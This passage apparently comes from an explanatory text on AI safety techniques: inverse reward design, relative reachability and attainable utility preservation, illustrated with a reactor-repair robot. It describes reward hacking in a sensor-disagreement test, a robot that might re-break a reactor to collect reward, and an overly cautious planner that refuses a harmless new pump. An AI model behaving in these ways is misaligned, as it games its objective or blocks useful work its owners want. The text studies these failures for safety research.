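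In their model, a list of measurable features φ describes each possible run of the robot. For the reactor, these could be the energy delivered, the radiation leaked and the number of people injured. A reward gives each feature a weight, and the run's total reward is the weighted sum. The designer writes the weights w̃, but the true weights w are unknown. The model assumes that

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β · wᵀφ̃),

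where M̃ is the training world and φ̃ is the list of average features the robot produces there when it follows the written reward. The product wᵀφ̃ is the true value of that behaviour. The designer is therefore more likely to write rewards that lead to good behaviour in training, and the number β sets how reliably the designer does this.

Bayes' rule reverses the formula and gives the probability of each set of true weights:

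P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β · wᵀφ̃) / Z(w).

P(w) is the probability of w before anyone sees the written reward. Z(w) adds up the exponential term for every reward the designer could have written. It is difficult to compute because it requires working out how the robot would behave under each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it, either by sampling possible rewards or by treating the robot's behaviour in training as if a person had demonstrated it.

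Suppose the reactor's owner either doesn't care about injuries outside or would give up 100,000 megawatt-hours to prevent one. The robot starts by giving each possibility a 50% chance. The designer could include an injury term in the reward but leaves it out.

If the training simulator contains no window or passer-by, nobody can be injured in it. The injury term then makes no difference to the robot's behaviour, so an owner who cares about injuries and one who doesn't would be equally satisfied with a reward that includes the term or one that omits it. The missing term is therefore no evidence of whether the owner cares, and the chance that they do stays at 50%.

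If the simulator does contain a passer-by, the robot takes the shortcut when the term is left out. This raises the true value from 9,000 to 9,400 for an indifferent owner, but lowers it to 8,400 for an owner who cares, because the 1% chance of an injury subtracts an average of 1,000 megawatt-hours. With β at 0.005 per megawatt-hour, the designer would leave out the term 88% of the time for the first owner and 5% of the time for the second. Leaving out the term is therefore evidence that lowers the chance that the owner cares from 50% to about 5%.

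Hobson's flawless simulator would therefore make this method less safe if the robot assumed that the designer had considered everything it simulates, including the nut's flight. Engineers would have to limit M̃ to the situations the designer had in mind, which could be far fewer than the simulator can calculate.

### Planning for the worst plausible reward

A robot that is uncertain about its reward still needs a way to choose a plan. If it uses the average of the possible rewards, it acts as though that average were certain. If it assigns a 30% chance to the owner caring about injuries, the shortcut has an average value of 9,100, which is still more than 9,000.

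Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead use a cautious planner. It draws a set of plausible weights w₁, w₂, … from the probabilities above and chooses the run ξ with the best worst case:

ξ* = argmax over ξ of minᵢ wᵢᵀφ(ξ).

The shortcut's worst case, in which the owner cares, is 8,400, and the ordinary procedure's worst case is 9,000. The cautious robot therefore chooses the ordinary procedure.

The researchers tested the method in *Lavaland*, a simulated grid on which a robot has to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, but the test maps also contained 5% lava, which the designer had forgotten. In the simplest version, one feature indicated lava. Because the training map had no lava, any weight on that feature would have produced the same behaviour in training. The cautious robot therefore avoided lava, while a robot that followed the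 written reward literally might drive through it.

In a harder version, no feature was labelled as lava. Each kind of ground produced a different pattern of 50 numbers, like sensor readings. The researchers trained a reward on 1,000 samples of dirt, grass and target squares. The cautious robot still avoided the lava because the lava's readings looked unfamiliar. All the methods did much worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as a target.

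Another version simulated reward hacking. Two sensors agreed about every square in training, but on the test map one sensor registered some squares as targets while the other registered them as grass. The written reward depended on only one sensor. The cautious robot could not determine which sensor the designer cared about, so it went to a target on which both agreed. In a power station, a robot designed this way might treat a zero reading from one radiation monitor as doubtful if a second monitor detected radiation.

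In the reactor example, whether the method works depends on the features. If they include only output and leaked radiation, the shortcut looks like an ordinary repair that finishes early, and no choice of weights can penalise the nut. The harder *Lavaland* tests suggest that nobody has to label projectiles, but the robot's data must look different when one is flying. A list of every object's speed would probably be enough. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn that their method works poorly if no weighted sum of the features comes close to the true reward.

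The cautious planner avoids unfamiliar good things as well as bad ones, such as the researchers' example of a giant pot of gold. A maintenance robot might refuse to use a new, quieter pump because no pump in training sounded like it. The researchers suggest that the robot could ask its designer about the features it is uncertain about. This could be very useful for the nut, because "May an object leave the building at 130 metres per second?" is much easier to answer than "May I open vacuum valve 6?"

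These results come from small maps on a computer. The planner has to solve the whole task repeatedly, which the researchers describe as a bottleneck. Their model of the designer is also simple, and they planned later work on systematic mistakes, which include forgetting everyone outside the building.

### Penalising side effects

A cautious planner needs to know which situations the designer considered. Side-effect penalties require less information about the designer because they discourage changes to the surroundings in general. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) describe a robot that knocks over a vase while moving a box across a room. A penalty for broken vases would not stop it from damaging the walls or shorting out an electrical socket. They expect side effects to be harmful on average, since people have often arranged their surroundings to their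 liking.

The simplest penalty measures how far the world has moved from its starting state. Later methods measure what the robot can no longer do. Relative reachability, which Victoria Krakovna and colleagues proposed in 2018, compares the current state c with a baseline state b, such as the state the world would be in if the robot had done nothing:

d = (1/N) · Σₛ max(0, ρ(b, s) − ρ(c, s)).

The sum covers all N possible states s, and ρ(b, s) is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how easily the robot can get from b to s. The training program subtracts λd from the reward, where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The robot loses reward only for states that have become harder to reach.

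A small model shows what this does to the shortcut. Suppose the nut is either inside or outside, and the passer-by is either unhurt or hurt, which makes four states. The robot can fire the nut but can't fetch it back, and only the nut can hurt anyone. From the start, it can reach three of the four states:

| State | Reachable at the start | Reachable after a miss | Reachable after a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
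| Nut inside, passer-by unhurt | Yes | No | No |
| Nut outside, passer-by unhurt | Yes | Yes | No |
| Nut outside, passer-by hurt | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nut inside, passer-by hurt | No | No | No |

If each reachable state counts as 1, the penalty after a miss is λ × 2/4, because the robot can no longer reach two of the states. The penalty after a hit is also λ × 2/4. With λ above 800 megawatt-hours, either penalty exceeds the 400 megawatt-hours gained by the shortcut, so the robot keeps the chamber shut. But the calculation treats losing a nut and injuring a person as equally serious.

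That would cause trouble in ordinary maintenance, which uses up gaskets, oil and cleaning fluid. If the states describe all of these in detail, every repair does something irreversible and is penalized. If they describe only the reactor, the penalty doesn't apply to the nut. The designer still has to decide which parts of the world the states should describe, even without having to list harms.

Attainable utility preservation, developed by Alexander Turner, Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Prasad Tadepalli, measures the robot's ability to pursue other goals. In a simple form, the reward for taking action a in state s becomes

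R(s, a) − (λ/n) · Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|,

where ∅ means doing nothing. Qᵢ is the total reward the robot could expect if it took the action and then pursued extra goal number i. The designer can choose these n goals at random. Suppose there are ten, and one of them is worth 1 point only while the nut is within reach. Firing the nut then costs λ/10, so λ has to exceed 4,000 to prevent the shortcut. If none of the goals involves the nut or anything it might hit, the penalty for firing it is zero.

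This penalty applies to gains in ability as well as losses, so it discourages a robot from acquiring equipment or influence it doesn't need. But it may also penalise a successful repair that lets the robot do new things. Relative reachability doesn't penalise new options.

Both methods passed an early test in a small simulated grid, where an agent had to move a box out of its way. The agent took a longer route to avoid pushing the box into a corner, where it could never retrieve it. Turner and colleagues later reduced side effects in *SafeLife*, a computer game with larger and more complicated grids. None of these experiments involved a physical robot or required an agent to use up parts to repair a machine.

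### What counts as doing nothing

Side-effect penalties depend heavily on the baseline against which changes are measured. If the baseline is the starting state, the robot has a reason to prevent every change, including changes that people make. If a technician moves a ladder, the world becomes less like the baseline, so the robot might move the ladder back.

The baseline could instead be the world as it would have been if the robot had never started. This removes the penalty for the technician's ladder, but it can reward the robot for undoing its own useful work. Without the robot, the reactor would still be broken, so a penalty that counts every difference from the baseline also counts the repair. The robot might then break the reactor again after collecting its reward for fixing it.

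A third choice is to compare each action with doing nothing from that moment on, as the formula for attainable utility preservation does. The robot then earns no credit for undoing a finished repair. This comparison also counts the nut's flight as an effect of opening the valve, because the nut would have stayed where it was if the robot had paused.

But stopping can cause harm. Amodei and colleagues point out that a robot carrying a heavy box can't safely stop moving its motors. The same problem occurred in a real accident at the chemical plant whose computer froze its controls during a fault. Instead of inaction, Amodei and colleagues suggest starting with a policy that people know to be safe, even if it isn't the most efficient, and improving it from there.

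How the training program measures change also matters. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a spinning fan, which could count as constantly changing or as not changing at all. They also propose learning the penalty from many different tasks. A painting robot and a cleaning robot should both avoid knocking over furniture, so experience with one could help the other. Another option they consider is penalising a robot for being in a position to cause harm easily, such as carrying a bucket of water into a room full of electronics. One way to measure this is by how much information the robot's actions carry about what happens next. That measure can be badly misleading, because a button that cuts the power to a million homes counts as only one bit.

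For the reactor, the technicians' ordinary procedure is probably the best baseline. It ends with a working reactor, so the robot has no reason to undo the repair, and using up gaskets doesn't count as a side effect because technicians use them up too. The nut's flight does count if the comparison includes objects outside the building. But a harmless new method would also differ from the ordinary procedure, so the robot would lose reward for some of the improvements its owner bought it to find.
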